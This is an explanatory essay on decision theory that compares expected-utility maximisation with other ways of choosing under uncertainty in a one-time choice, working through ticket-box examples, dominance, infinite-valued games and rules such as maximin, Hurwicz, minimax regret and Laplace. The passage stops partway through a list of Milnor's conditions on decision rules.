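# Maximising Utility in a One-Time Choice, With and Without Expected Utility

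## What does it mean to maximise a utility function?

Decision theory studies how people and other agents choose, and how they ought to choose given what they want and believe. One of its main tools is the utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. To maximise a utility function is to choose the option whose outcome has the highest number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the orthodox view for cases where the agent doesn't know what the outcome will be. The agent should then maximise expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

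Some people find that advice odd for a choice they will make only once. An agent might argue that because it has one chance and only one result will come about, it wants the most utility, not the most expected utility. This goal determines the agent's choice if each option leads to a single known result. But if some options could lead to several results, the agent still needs a rule for comparing one spread of possible results with another.

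### States, options and outcomes

Bradley's *Decision Theory* (2014) gives the example of someone who can walk or take the bus to an appointment. The bus is faster if traffic is light but much slower if it is heavy.

| | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the bus** | Arrive late, pay for a ticket | Arrive early, pay for a ticket |
| **Walk** | Arrive a little late, no ticket | Arrive a little late, no ticket |

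The columns are *states*, which are ways the world might be that the agent does not control. The rows are *options*, the things the agent can choose. Each cell holds the *outcome* that the state and option together determine, described by everything about the result that the agent cares about. Walking is a *constant option* because it has the same outcome in both states. Taking the bus is non-constant.

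This layout goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) calls the options "acts" and defines an act as a function that attaches a consequence to every state. Two options with the same outcome in every state are therefore the same option. An agent may be unsure what an option would lead to even in a given state. The traveller, for instance, may not know whether the person she is meeting will wait for her. Savage's solution is to split the states more finely, so that "heavy traffic and he waits" and "heavy traffic and he leaves" become separate columns.

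The demand that an outcome be a complete description affects which options count as constant. Savage imagines a person who is going on a picnic and can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. If owning the suit were an outcome, then buying it would be a constant option, since the buyer owns the suit wherever the picnic takes place. Savage rejects this description because the buyer cares about experiences, such as a swim with friends or an afternoon on a beach with a new racket and nobody to play with, and these depend on where the picnic is. So an option can look safe merely because its results are described too coarsely. In practice nobody can list everything, and Savage concedes that how much detail to include is a matter of judgement for which he has no general rule.

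### Utility, probability and expected utility

An *outcome utility* is a number attached to an outcome. Bradley gives arriving late by bus a utility of −2, arriving early by bus 1, and walking −1. These numbers are not sums of money, because the same sum can have a different value to different people. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man can reasonably pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, while a pauper cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports that the classical utilitarians read utility as pleasure or happiness, and that most decision theorists now read it as a measure of what the agent prefers. On that reading the agent need not be selfish, since a person can prefer giving money away to spending it on dinners. How to arrive at particular numbers is contested.

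A *probability* is a number between 0 and 1 attached to a state, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. It is commonly understood as either a degree of belief or an objective chance. If it is a degree of belief, the traveller who gives heavy traffic a probability of one half is as confident of heavy traffic as of light. An example of an objective chance is the chance of drawing a marked ticket from a well-shuffled box. The definition of expected utility works with either interpretation.

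That definition is as follows. Let *f* be an option, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ the states, P(*s*) the probability of a state, and *u*(*f*(*s*)) the utility of the outcome that the option has in that state. Then:

EU(*f*) = P(*s*₁) × *u*(*f*(*s*₁)) + P(*s*₂) × *u*(*f*(*s*₂)) + … + P(*s*ₙ) × *u*(*f*(*s*ₙ))

In words, an option's expected utility is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by the probability of its state. If heavy and light traffic are equally probable, the bus has an expected utility of (0.5 × −2) + (0.5 × 1) = −0.5, which is higher than walking's −1. If heavy traffic is more than two-thirds probable, walking has the higher expected utility. The traveller cannot end up with a utility of −0.5, because taking the bus gives her either −2 or 1.

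The formula applies the same probabilities to every row, which is reasonable only if the choice has no bearing on which state occurs. The traffic case meets this condition because waiting for a bus does not change the traffic. Decision theorists disagree about puzzles in which the condition fails, for reasons that have little to do with whether a choice is repeated.

### When each option has one known outcome

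Suppose now that every option is constant. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent choosing a holiday ranks Amsterdam lowest, Bangkok next and Cardiff highest. Each choice leads to the holiday it names. "Maximise utility" is then a complete instruction, because the agent can simply pick the option whose outcome has the highest number. If two options tie for the top, either will do.

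The agent needs no probabilities for this. A constant option has the same utility *u* in every state, and the probabilities sum to 1, so its expected utility is also *u* whatever the probabilities are. An agent who wants the most utility and an agent who wants the most expected utility will therefore choose alike among constant options. The choice doesn't need to be repeated either. An agent who will take only one holiday in its life gets the best one available by choosing Cardiff.

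The instruction also asks very little of the numbers. Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 for the three cities lead to the same choice as 0, 5 and 1,000, since Cardiff has the highest number both times. An *ordinal scale* is a set of numbers of which only the order carries information, and here such a scale is enough. Bradley states the general result: if one set of numbers represents a ranking, so does any other set that keeps the same order. (Averages are less forgiving, and the size of the gaps matters to them.)

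An agent has a utility function only if it can compare any two of the outcomes and its comparisons do not run in a circle. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff has no utility function, because Cardiff's utility would have to be higher than itself. Savage shows that when the list of options is finite and the ranking meets both conditions, there is always at least one option to which the agent prefers no other.

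The word "finite" excludes the one exception. Suppose a benefactor invites the agent to name a number and promises to deliver that much utility. Whatever number the agent names, a higher one would have been better. Every option has a certain outcome, but none is best, so the agent cannot follow the instruction to maximise utility.

There may be no best option even when the utility on offer is limited. Savage asks which income a person should choose if free to pick any amount below $100,000 a year, ignoring that money comes in whole pennies. There is no highest such amount. An online essay, *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, gives a similar case in terms of utility. The agent names any number *r* greater than zero and receives 1 − *r*, plus compensation for whatever it lost in the time spent choosing. Naming 0.01 gives 0.99 and naming 0.005 gives 0.995. Halving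 the number always gives a little more, but never 1. The difficulty arises because for every option there is a better one, and it would arise even if all the utilities were small.

It is less clear what an agent should do in such a case. A contributor to AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, grants that whatever amount someone picks, it would have been rational to ask for more, but doubts that this makes it irrational to stop. People who settle for a good enough result in ordinary life are not obviously irrational. That seems a fair reply, but settling for enough is a different policy from maximising. Savage thinks infinite lists need careful handling because they can easily produce unrealistic conclusions. If the penny is again the smallest unit in his example, $99,999.99 is the best choice and the puzzle disappears.

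### Four options with uncertain outcomes

Most choices are more like the bus than the holiday. The following example has three states and four options, one of them constant. The states' probabilities come from a box of ten tickets, six marked A, three marked B and one marked C. The agent chooses an option, someone draws one ticket, and the agent receives the option's outcome whose utility is in the column for that letter.

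| Option | State A (probability 0.6) | State B (probability 0.3) | State C (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Likely** | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Balanced** | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| **Long shot** | 1 | 1 | 20 |

Each row shows everything that could happen to an agent who has chosen that option. Safe brings 4 whatever the ticket. Likely brings 6 more often than not and otherwise nothing. Each column shows what every option would bring if that ticket came up. An agent who knew the ticket in advance would be back in the case of certainty and could pick the largest number in the column, which is Likely if the ticket is A, Balanced if it is B, and Long shot if it is C. Such an agent would never pick Safe, although Safe is the only option that guarantees more than 3.

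The expected utilities work out like this:

- Safe: (0.6 × 4) + (0.3 × 4) + (0.1 × 4) = 4
- Likely: (0.6 × 6) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.1 × 0) = 3.6
- Balanced: (0.6 × 3) + (0.3 × 10) + (0.1 × 3) = 5.1
- Long shot: (0.6 × 1) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.1 × 20) = 2.9

Balanced has the highest expected utility, but this gives the agent a reason to choose it only if there is a reason to rank options by their averages. Other rules rank the same four options differently. The agent also cannot rule out any option just by comparing rows of the table, because for any two options, each has a higher utility than the other in at least one column.

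### Two meanings of "one-time"

The agent who wants utility rather than expected utility relies on the fact that it will choose only once. "Choose only once" can mean two things.

A *one-time choice* can mean one that the agent faces only once, with no later repetitions over which good and bad results could average out. The web article *Expected Utility Maximization* gives the example of choosing a career. People do change careers, but only a limited number of times, and no one can average the results over hundreds of working lives. By contrast, a shop that sets its prices every morning can expect some good and bad days to cancel out.

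The phrase can also mean that only one outcome will actually happen, which is true of every choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in the standard set-up, each complete possibility contains exactly one state, one option that the agent takes, and one outcome that follows. An agent who draws from the box of tickets on a hundred days gets one outcome each day, not an average.

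Savage treats a chain of decisions as one choice of a plan. A cook adding an egg that may be rotten to an omelette can choose "break it into the bowl and, in case of disaster, have toast", which is a single option that covers the later decision too. Similarly, a policy for all hundred draws is one option, and its outcome is the complete record of the hundred results, which also happens only once. The definitions of state, option, outcome and expected utility don't mention repetition. *One-Off Decisions*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, applies the formula to a delivery robot that chooses once between a short route and a longer, safer one. It bases this on a result about the robot's preferences and doesn't rely on further trips.

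If an agent rejects averaging because only one outcome will occur, the same reason therefore applies to the shopkeeper's prices and to each of the hundred draws. If choosing once is special, it must be because there are no later choices whose results could be added to this one.

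## What could "maximise utility" mean when the outcome is uncertain?

A non-constant option gives the agent a list of possible utilities instead of a single one. Balanced, for example, brings 3, 10 or 3, depending on the ticket. The number 10 is higher than 4, but that doesn't settle whether the list 3, 10, 3 is higher than Safe's list of 4, 4, 4. Balanced has the larger number in one column and the smaller number in the other two, so an agent that wants the most utility still doesn't know which option to take.

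### What the order of the numbers can settle

An agent can compare some lists without using probabilities. Suppose a fifth option brings 3, 9 and 3 in the three states. Balanced brings the same in states A and C and more in state B, so an agent that takes Balanced cannot end up with less and may end up with more. This is *statewise dominance*, where one option is at least as good as another in every state and better in at least one. The reasoning requires that the choice has no effect on which state occurs. If choosing Balanced removed the B tickets from the box, Balanced would always bring 3, while the fifth option might still bring 9.

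*Stochastic dominance* does use probabilities. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of utility, and more likely to reach some level. Consider an option that brings 10 in state A and 3 in states B and C. It doesn't dominate Balanced statewise, because Balanced is better if the ticket is B. But it stochastically dominates Balanced, because it has a 0.6 probability of bringing 10, compared with 0.3 for Balanced, and both bring 3 otherwise. An agent could prefer Balanced only if it cared which ticket brought the 10, but the utilities already include everything the agent cares about.

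An option that dominates another statewise also dominates it stochastically, provided that the states in which it does better have some probability of occurring. This is because the better option reaches any given level on every ticket where the worse one does. An option can also dominate stochastically without dominating statewise, as the example with 10 in state A shows.

Neither relation ranks any of the four options in the running example against another. As the comparison of rows showed, there is no statewise dominance among them. To check for stochastic dominance, the agent needs the probability that each option will bring at least a certain utility:

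| Option | At least 1 | At least 3 | At least 4 | At least 6 | At least 10 | At least 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Likely** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Balanced** | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Long shot** | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

One option dominates another if its row is nowhere lower than the other's, but this is not true of any pair here. Only Safe is certain to bring at least 4, but it is also the only option with no chance of reaching 6. Likely has a better chance than Balanced of reaching 4 and a better chance than Long shot of reaching 3, but a worse chance than either of reaching 1. Long shot has a worse chance than Balanced of reaching each level from 3 to 10, but a better chance of reaching 20.

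Mathematicians call a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked a partial order. An agent can use a partial order to discard options, but in this example there is nothing to discard. "Maximise utility" therefore needs an addition before it picks any of the four. The agent could aim at the highest utility that will actually come about, at the highest that could come about, at the highest average, or at the best chance of doing better than the other options would have done. Each of these aims has some claim to be what the instruction means. (Other rules look at an option's worst outcome, at its median or at the regret it might cause.)

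### The highest actual utility

On the most literal reading, the agent should choose the option that will in fact bring the most utility. That is Likely if the ticket is A, Balanced if it is B and Long shot if it is C. If the ticket is already face down on the table when the agent chooses, one of these answers is already correct, but the agent cannot tell which because it cannot see the ticket. If it could, its average result would be (0.6 × 6) + (0.3 × 10) + (0.1 × 20) = 8.6, well above the 5.1 of Balanced. The difference is the value of knowing the ticket before choosing.

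Philosophers disagree about whether there is always a correct answer about what another choice would have led to. Suppose the draw comes after the choice, the agent takes Safe, and the ticket is B. Anyone who claims that Balanced would have been better assumes that the same ticket would have come up if the agent had chosen Balanced. Objective consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, relies on claims of this kind. In *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals*, Hajek regards its foundations as "highly dubious". The running example avoids the problem by defining a state as something that the choice does not affect.

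Even if there is a correct answer, it may be reasonable to choose an option that is certain not to be it. The philosopher Frank Jackson made this point in 1991 with a medical example. A doctor, Jill, has three drugs that she could give to her patient, John. One is sure to cure him but will have uncomfortable side effects. Of the other two, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and Jill does not know which is which. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, attaches some illustrative numbers to the outcomes:

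| Option | First risky drug is the cure (probability 0.5) | Second risky drug is the cure (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First risky drug** | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| **Second risky drug** | −100 | 100 | 0 |
| **Reliable drug** | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| **No drug** | −50 | −50 | −50 |

In each column, one of the risky drugs has a utility of 100, so Jill knows that the reliable drug will not have the highest actual utility, whichever state she is in. It still seems the sensible drug to prescribe. To have any chance of the highest actual utility, she would have to give John a risky drug, which has an even chance of killing him. Likewise, an agent could have good reason to choose Safe even though it never turns out to be the best option.

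Jackson concluded that the best actual result cannot by itself guide a choice. Heydari Fard (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, quotes his reason that a guide to action "must in some appropriate sense be present to the agent's mind". Jill has no way to know whether the first risky drug is the cure, so she can act only on her evidence about the drugs.

One possible conclusion is that Jill ought to maximise expected utility instead. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman drew a similar conclusion about moral obligation. He argues that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong, yet a conscientious doctor would prescribe the reliable drug while knowing that it is not the best. He concludes that an act is not wrong just because it falls short of the best actual result, and proposes that people ought to do what has the greatest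 expected value.

In *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, Smith (2011) traces the structure of the drug case to a 1980 book by Donald Regan and replies that the same argument would also defeat the standard of expected value. She describes another doctor, Harry, whose patient has a tremor. Harry can do nothing, which might at worst leave the patient with the tremor and without the use of her right foot. He can also choose between two treatments, either of which might cost her the use of a hand. He cannot estimate the probabilities, but a senior colleague has reliably told him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor in Harry's position would do nothing rather than risk the patient's hand. He would then knowingly do what is wrong by the standard of expected value, just as Jill knowingly does what is wrong by the standard of actual value.

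Smith concludes that Zimmerman's argument is defective, but not that everyone should follow a rule that looks only at the worst outcome, since a further example could defeat that rule in the same way. Her conclusion seems right, and it limits what the drug case can show. Jill needs to choose by something other than actual utility, but it need not be an average. A rule that looks only at the worst outcome would also lead her to the reliable drug, because 75 is better than −100 and −50.

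Heydari Fard reports that in 1984 the philosopher Peter Railton defended actual utility as the standard of a good choice but left the method of choosing open. On his view, the actual consequences determine which act is right, and people have to learn from experience which ways of deciding tend to lead to right acts. This position is consistent, since an agent that takes Balanced and then sees an A ticket can agree that Likely would have been better without admitting a mistake in its reasoning. But an agent that has not yet chosen among the four options still needs a method.

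Feldman doubts that expected utility is much of an improvement in this respect. To calculate it, Jill would need a list of everything she could do, and he found a website listing at least 24,000 drugs available for prescription in the United States. For each possible prescription, she would need every possible outcome, its value and its probability. Feldman thinks this is harder than working out which act is actually best. This is a fair objection to anyone who recommends expected utility because it is easy to calculate, but Jill often doesn't need all this information. If the two risky drugs are equally likely to be the cure, the reliable drug has a higher expected utility than either of them as long as its utility is more than halfway from death to a complete cure. She can be confident that it is without knowing the exact numbers. The difficulty doesn't arise in the ticket example, because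 the agent already has all the probabilities and utilities.

### The highest achievable utility

An agent might instead use *maximax*, the rule of picking the option whose best possible outcome is highest. The best outcomes in the table are 4 for Safe, 6 for Likely, 10 for Balanced and 20 for Long shot, so the agent should take Long shot.

Maximax ignores the probabilities. If only one ticket in a box of a million were marked C, maximax would still pick Long shot, which would bring 1 on the other 999,999 tickets. Choosing only once does not strengthen the case for maximax, because a single draw is no more likely to produce a C ticket than any one draw in a series. Even with the original box, Long shot brings 1 on nine tickets out of ten, when Safe would have brought 4 and Balanced at least 3.

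The rule also ignores everything below an option's best outcome. Compare Long shot with an option that brings 19, 19 and 20. Both have a best outcome of 20, so maximax ranks them equally, even though the second option dominates Long shot statewise. A tie-breaker could fix this case, but it wouldn't help if the second option brought 19, 19 and 19.99. Maximax would then pick Long shot, and the agent would give up 18 units of utility in states A and B to gain 0.01 in state C.

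There are situations in which maximax is the right rule. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, consider an agent that chooses first and an environment that responds. If the environment is another agent with exactly the same goals, it will respond in whatever way is best for the first agent, which can therefore count on the best outcome of whatever it chooses. If the environment has exactly opposite goals, the first agent can count only on the worst outcome. If the response is random, Ortega and colleagues use the expected utility. The running example gives these values when someone picks the ticket after seeing which option the agent has taken:

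| Option | A friend picks the ticket | The draw is random | An opponent picks the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Likely** | 6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| **Balanced** | 10 | 5.1 | 3 |
| **Long shot** | 20 | 2.9 | 1 |

When a friend picks the ticket, Long shot is best, because the friend will pick C and the agent will get 20. Long shot is also best if the agent can pick the ticket, but then A, B and C are no longer states in the sense defined earlier, because the agent controls them. The agent has twelve options, one for each combination of a row and a column, and each has a known outcome. Maximax then gives the right answer because there is no uncertainty left, and the agent takes the highest number.

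An agent may also have partial control over which state occurs. Suppose that it can try to bring about any state it likes, that it succeeds with probability *q*, and that a failed attempt leads to an ordinary random draw. If the agent takes Long shot and tries for C, its expected utility is 20*q* + 2.9(1 − *q*). If it takes Balanced and tries for B, its expected utility is 10*q* + 5.1(1 − *q*). Long shot has the higher expected utility once *q* is above about 0.18. So an ambitious agent can aim high without using maximax, because the probabilities already include any effect its efforts have on the chance of a great result. Wanting the 20 is not a reason to expect it if those efforts make no difference.

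### The highest average

Expected utility ranks Balanced first, with an average of 5.1, but an agent that takes Balanced will get either 3 or 10. Someone who chooses only once may therefore seem to have a good reason to disregard the average.

The name "expected utility" adds to the confusion. As Feldman points out, an act's expected utility is not the amount of utility that anyone expects it to have. In his version of the drug case, each risky drug has an expected utility of 0, although Jill knows that the result will be either 100 or −100.

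The average is there to rank the options, and it can do this without predicting a result. To see how, compare Balanced with Safe one state at a time. In state A, the agent loses 1 by taking Balanced instead of Safe. In state B it gains 6, and in state C it loses 1. Weighting each difference by its probability gives:

(0.6 × −1) + (0.3 × 6) + (0.1 × −1) = 1.1

This equals 5.1 − 4. Ranking Balanced above Safe by their averages therefore means judging that a 0.3 probability of gaining 6 outweighs a 0.7 probability of losing 1. Each of these gains and losses could happen, and nobody has to believe that the agent will receive 5.1.

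Besides, many ways of scoring a list produce numbers that are not on it. The midpoint between the best and worst outcomes of Balanced is 6.5, which is also impossible. Maximax always produces a score the agent could receive, such as the 20 for Long shot, but this does not make it a better rule. An agent that wants to reject averaging needs a different objection, and could ask why a possible gain of 6 should make up for a probable loss of 1 when there will be no later draws in which to collect the gain. That objection is about the weights, and it would apply even if 5.1 were a possible result.

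In a table like this one, the average always agrees with both kinds of dominance. Another way of calculating it shows why. Balanced guarantees 3 and has a 0.3 probability of bringing 7 more, so its average is 3 + (0.3 × 7) = 5.1. Long shot guarantees 1 and has a 0.1 probability of bringing 19 more, so its average is 2.9. An option that is at least as likely as another to reach each level, and more likely to reach some, must therefore have the higher average. The average also ranks the pairs that dominance does not rank.

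### When there is no average to maximise

If a table has a finite number of states and every utility in it is finite, each option has an average utility. With infinitely many states, an option may not have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several games that show this. The oldest of them, the St Petersburg game, first appears in a 1713 letter by the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli.

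Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player gets 2 if this happens on the first flip, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 if it happens on the third, and so on, with the prize doubling each time. The probability of each prize is half that of the one before, so the sum is:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum grows without limit. If the prizes are in dollars, the expected utility may still be finite, because each extra dollar may add less utility than the one before. But if the prizes are in units of utility, the expected utility is infinite. An agent that ranks options by average utility would then give up any guaranteed amount of utility, even a million, to play once. Half of all plays bring just 2, and only one in 512 brings 1,024 or more.

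The Petrograd game adds 1 to every prize in the St Petersburg game. It gives a better prize however the coin falls, so it statewise dominates the St Petersburg game. Both games have infinite averages, so comparing the averages does not show that the Petrograd game is better.

In the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hajek published in 2004, the average is undefined. If the first heads comes on flip *n*, the prize is 2ⁿ/*n* when *n* is odd, and the player loses that amount when *n* is even. The first few results are therefore 2, −2, about 2.67 and −4. Multiplying each by its probability gives:

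1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order, the sum of the terms approaches about 0.69. If two negative terms follow each positive one, the sum approaches about 0.35, and other orders can make it approach any number. The order in which an agent lists the states in a table does not change how good the options are, so there seems to be no good reason to treat one of these totals as the true average. The Altadena game adds 1 to every result of the Pasadena game, so it is plainly better, but neither game has an average that could show this.

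One repair, proposed by the philosopher Mark Colyvan in 2008, is to average the differences between two options instead of averaging each option separately, as in the comparison of Balanced and Safe above. The Petrograd game is better than the St Petersburg game by 1 in every state, so the average difference is 1. The same is true of the Altadena game compared with the Pasadena game. This works because the two games in each pair depend on the same coin flips. Christopher Meacham later extended the idea to options whose good and bad results fall in different states, by first arranging each option's results from worst to best. Also in 2008, Kenny Easwaran proposed a looser kind of average that equals the ordinary average whenever one exists, and that also exists for the Pasadena game.

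A single outcome of infinite utility causes similar trouble. In Pascal's Wager, for instance, eternal life with God has infinite utility. Any option with a nonzero probability of that outcome, and only finite losses otherwise, then has infinite average utility. An option with a 0.9 probability of eternal life would therefore tie with one that has a 0.1 probability.

Some philosophers respond by extending the numbers used for utilities so that infinite values can differ in size. Others argue that utility must have an upper limit, which would rule out prizes that keep doubling. None of these problems arise in the running example, which has three states and no utility above 20. But they show that "choose the highest average" doesn't settle every choice someone could describe. In the Petrograd and Altadena games, dominance identifies the better option, and the responses have to be designed to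 agree with it.

### The best chance of coming out ahead

An agent with only one chance might want the option that will probably turn out better than the alternatives. It could compare the options in pairs and prefer whichever is more likely to have the higher utility. Likely is better than the other three in state A, so it beats each of them with probability 0.6. Safe beats Balanced with probability 0.7, and both beat Long shot with probability 0.9. The resulting ranking is Likely, Safe, Balanced and Long shot.

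This reading does use probabilities, and it may come closest to what people mean when they say they just want to win. But it ignores how much the agent wins or loses by. If Likely brought 4.01 in state A instead of 6, it would still beat Safe with probability 0.6. The agent would therefore give up a certain 4 and accept a 0.4 probability of getting nothing, for a 0.6 probability of an extra 0.01. Raising the 10 in Balanced to 10,000 would make no difference either, since Likely would still beat Balanced in state A.

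There is a more basic problem, which is that the comparisons can run in a circle. Suppose that there are three equally likely states and three options:

| Option | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Green** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Blue** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Red is better than Green in the first and third states, Green is better than Blue in the first and second, and Blue is better than Red in the second and third. Each of these comparisons holds with a probability of two-thirds, so whichever option the agent takes, another would probably have been better. Three voters who ranked three candidates in this pattern would have the same problem, because a majority would prefer another candidate to whoever won.

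A circle of this kind breaks *transitivity*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Transitivity requires that if one option is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. In the holiday example, the circle was in the agent's ranking of the outcomes. Here the agent's utilities for the outcomes are consistent, and the circle comes from how it compares the options.

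Red, Green and Blue each bring 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. They have the same average, and neither kind of dominance ranks one above another. Pairwise comparison distinguishes between them only because a single draw determines all three results. If each option had its own draw, the two options in any pair would be equally likely to beat each other.

Separate draws can still produce circles. For example, suppose one box holds tickets numbered 2, 4 and 9, a second holds 1, 6 and 8, and a third holds 3, 5 and 7. Drawing one ticket at random from each of two boxes gives nine equally likely combinations. The first box beats the second in five of them, the second beats the third in five, and the third beats the first in five. The tickets in each box average 5.

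An agent can avoid circles by instead asking which option is most likely to be the best of all those available. Each option then has a single probability of being best, and ranking options by a single number cannot produce a circle. Red, Green and Blue tie at one-third each. In the running example, Likely has a probability of 0.6, Balanced 0.3, Long shot 0.1 and Safe 0.

The answer now depends on which other options are available. Suppose the agent numbers the six A tickets and receives two more options. One brings 7 on the first two A tickets, the other brings 7 on the next two, and each brings nothing on any other ticket. Of the ten tickets, Likely is now best on only two, each new option on two, Balanced on three and Long shot on one. The agent therefore switches from Likely to Balanced, although neither has changed and it would not choose either new option.

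## Which rules can rank uncertain options, and what does each choose?

An agent that picks the option most likely to be best can switch from Likely to Balanced because of options it would never take. Most other rules avoid this by scoring each option separately. The score depends on which of the option's possible outcomes count, how much weight each gets, and how the weighted utilities are combined. Expected utility counts every outcome, weights its utility by its probability and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the adding up, which it calls the "aggregation norm", as a separate component of the theory, so an agent can accept all the utilities and probabilities in the table and still reject the averaging.

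A rule must also rank constant options by their utility, so that a certain 4 ranks above a certain 3. All the rules in this section do so, because if every outcome of an option has a utility of 4, its worst outcome, median and average are all 4. An agent that had only ever chosen between known outcomes therefore could not tell from its past choices which of these rules it was following.

### Rules that use only the utilities

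Suppose nobody has told the agent how many tickets of each letter are in the box. In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson (2022) uses the term "decisions under ignorance" for choices in which the agent lacks probabilities for some of the possible outcomes. Such choices need not be one-time choices, since an agent could draw once from a box whose contents it knows, or a hundred times from one whose contents it doesn't. But ignorance and one-time choice often occur together, because people tend to have little evidence about a situation they have never faced before.

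Four well-known rules need only the utilities. They give these scores (the second column uses a weight of 0.15 on the best outcome, and in the third column a lower number is better):

| Option | Maximin: worst outcome | Hurwicz: weighted best and worst | Minimax regret: largest regret | Laplace: plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| **Likely** | 0 | 0.9 | 20 | 2 |
| **Balanced** | 3 | 4.05 | 17 | 5.33 |
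| **Long shot** | 1 | 3.85 | 9 | 7.33 |

*Maximin* picks the option whose worst possible outcome is highest. An option's score is its lowest *u*(*f*(*s*)) in any state, and Safe scores highest with 4. Someone who chooses only once may like this rule because the guarantee does not depend on repetition, and Safe yields 4 after a single draw. But the rule suits an agent that wants a guarantee, however often it chooses. Maximin also picks Safe for a series of a hundred draws, because Safe guarantees a total of 400 and Balanced guarantees only 300.

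The guarantee can mean giving up much larger gains. Maximin picks Safe over an option that brings 3.99 in state A and 1,000 in states B and C. It also helps little when every option could end in disaster, as most real options could. The traveller could die in an accident whether she walks to her appointment or takes the bus. If death is the worst outcome either way, maximin ranks the two equally, however unlikely the accidents are. It even ranks Safe equally with an option that brings 4, 10 and 10. Leximin, a refinement, breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on.

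The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 that the best outcome should count as well. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he had in mind situations in which the evidence is too sparse for the agent to assign any probabilities. The agent picks a weight α between 0 and 1 and scores each option as follows:

H(*f*) = α × (best utility of *f*) + (1 − α) × (worst utility of *f*)

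A weight of α = 0 gives maximin and α = 1 gives maximax. The scores are 4 for Safe, 6α for Likely, 3 + 7α for Balanced and 1 + 19α for Long shot. Safe scores highest when α is below 1/7, Balanced when it is between 1/7 and 1/6, and Long shot when it is above 1/6. The Likely option never scores highest, because Balanced has a better worst outcome and a better best outcome.

An agent can find its own α by considering an option that brings 1 in one state and 0 in another. If it would exchange that option for a guaranteed 0.15 but for nothing less, its α is 0.15. An agent with that α takes Balanced, while one with an α of 0.14 takes Safe and one with 0.17 takes Long shot. Few people could state their attitude to the unknown this precisely, although with other sets of options the choice would be less sensitive to α. A more general problem is that the rule ignores every outcome between the worst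 and the best. Long shot, which brings 1, 1 and 20, gets the same score as an option that brings 1, 20 and 20, whatever the value of α.

Savage suggested a rule in 1951 that looks at what the agent might miss. An option's *regret* in a state is the difference between its utility there and the highest utility that any available option has there:

regret of *f* in *s* = (highest available utility in *s*) − *u*(*f*(*s*))

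*Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The highest utilities in the three columns are 6, 10 and 20, so Long shot has regrets of 5, 9 and 0. The other three options have their largest regret in state C, where they miss most of the 20. The rule therefore picks Long shot, even though it brings just 1 on nine tickets out of ten.

The name is also misleading, because regret in this sense is a difference between two utilities, not a feeling. If the agent would feel bad about missing the 20, that feeling is part of the outcome and should already have lowered its utility. The main objection to the rule is that an option's regrets depend on which other options are available. Suppose the agent receives a fifth option that brings 25 in state B and nothing otherwise. Long shot's regret in state B rises to 24, while the new option's largest regret is 20 and Balanced's is still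 17. The agent switches from Long shot to Balanced because of an option it does not take.

The *Laplace rule* treats the states as equally probable when the agent has no probabilities for them, and then takes the average:

L(*f*) = (*u*(*f*(*s*₁)) + *u*(*f*(*s*₂)) + … + *u*(*f*(*s*ₙ))) / *n*

This rule picks Long shot because it treats a C ticket as having one chance in three. But it is hard to decide what counts as one state. Suppose that A and B tickets may be red or blue, while C tickets are always red. Colour doesn't affect what any option brings, but the table now has five columns. Balanced averages (3 + 3 + 10 + 10 + 3) / 5 = 5.8 and Long shot averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 20) / 5 = 4.8, so the agent switches to Balanced. Gustafsson gives a smaller example, in which one option brings 8 and 2 and another brings 1 and 7. Their averages are 5 and 4, but splitting the second state in two changes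 them to 4 and 5.

### Conditions that no rule can meet together

These objections rely on general conditions that a good rule ought to meet. The mathematician John Milnor, in *Games Against Nature* (1951), studied which rules meet which conditions, and published the results as a book chapter in 1954. He was only just out of his undergraduate degree at the time, according to *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020). Six of his conditions, in plain words, are:

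- **Ordering:** the rule ranks every pair of options, and the ranking does not run in a circle.
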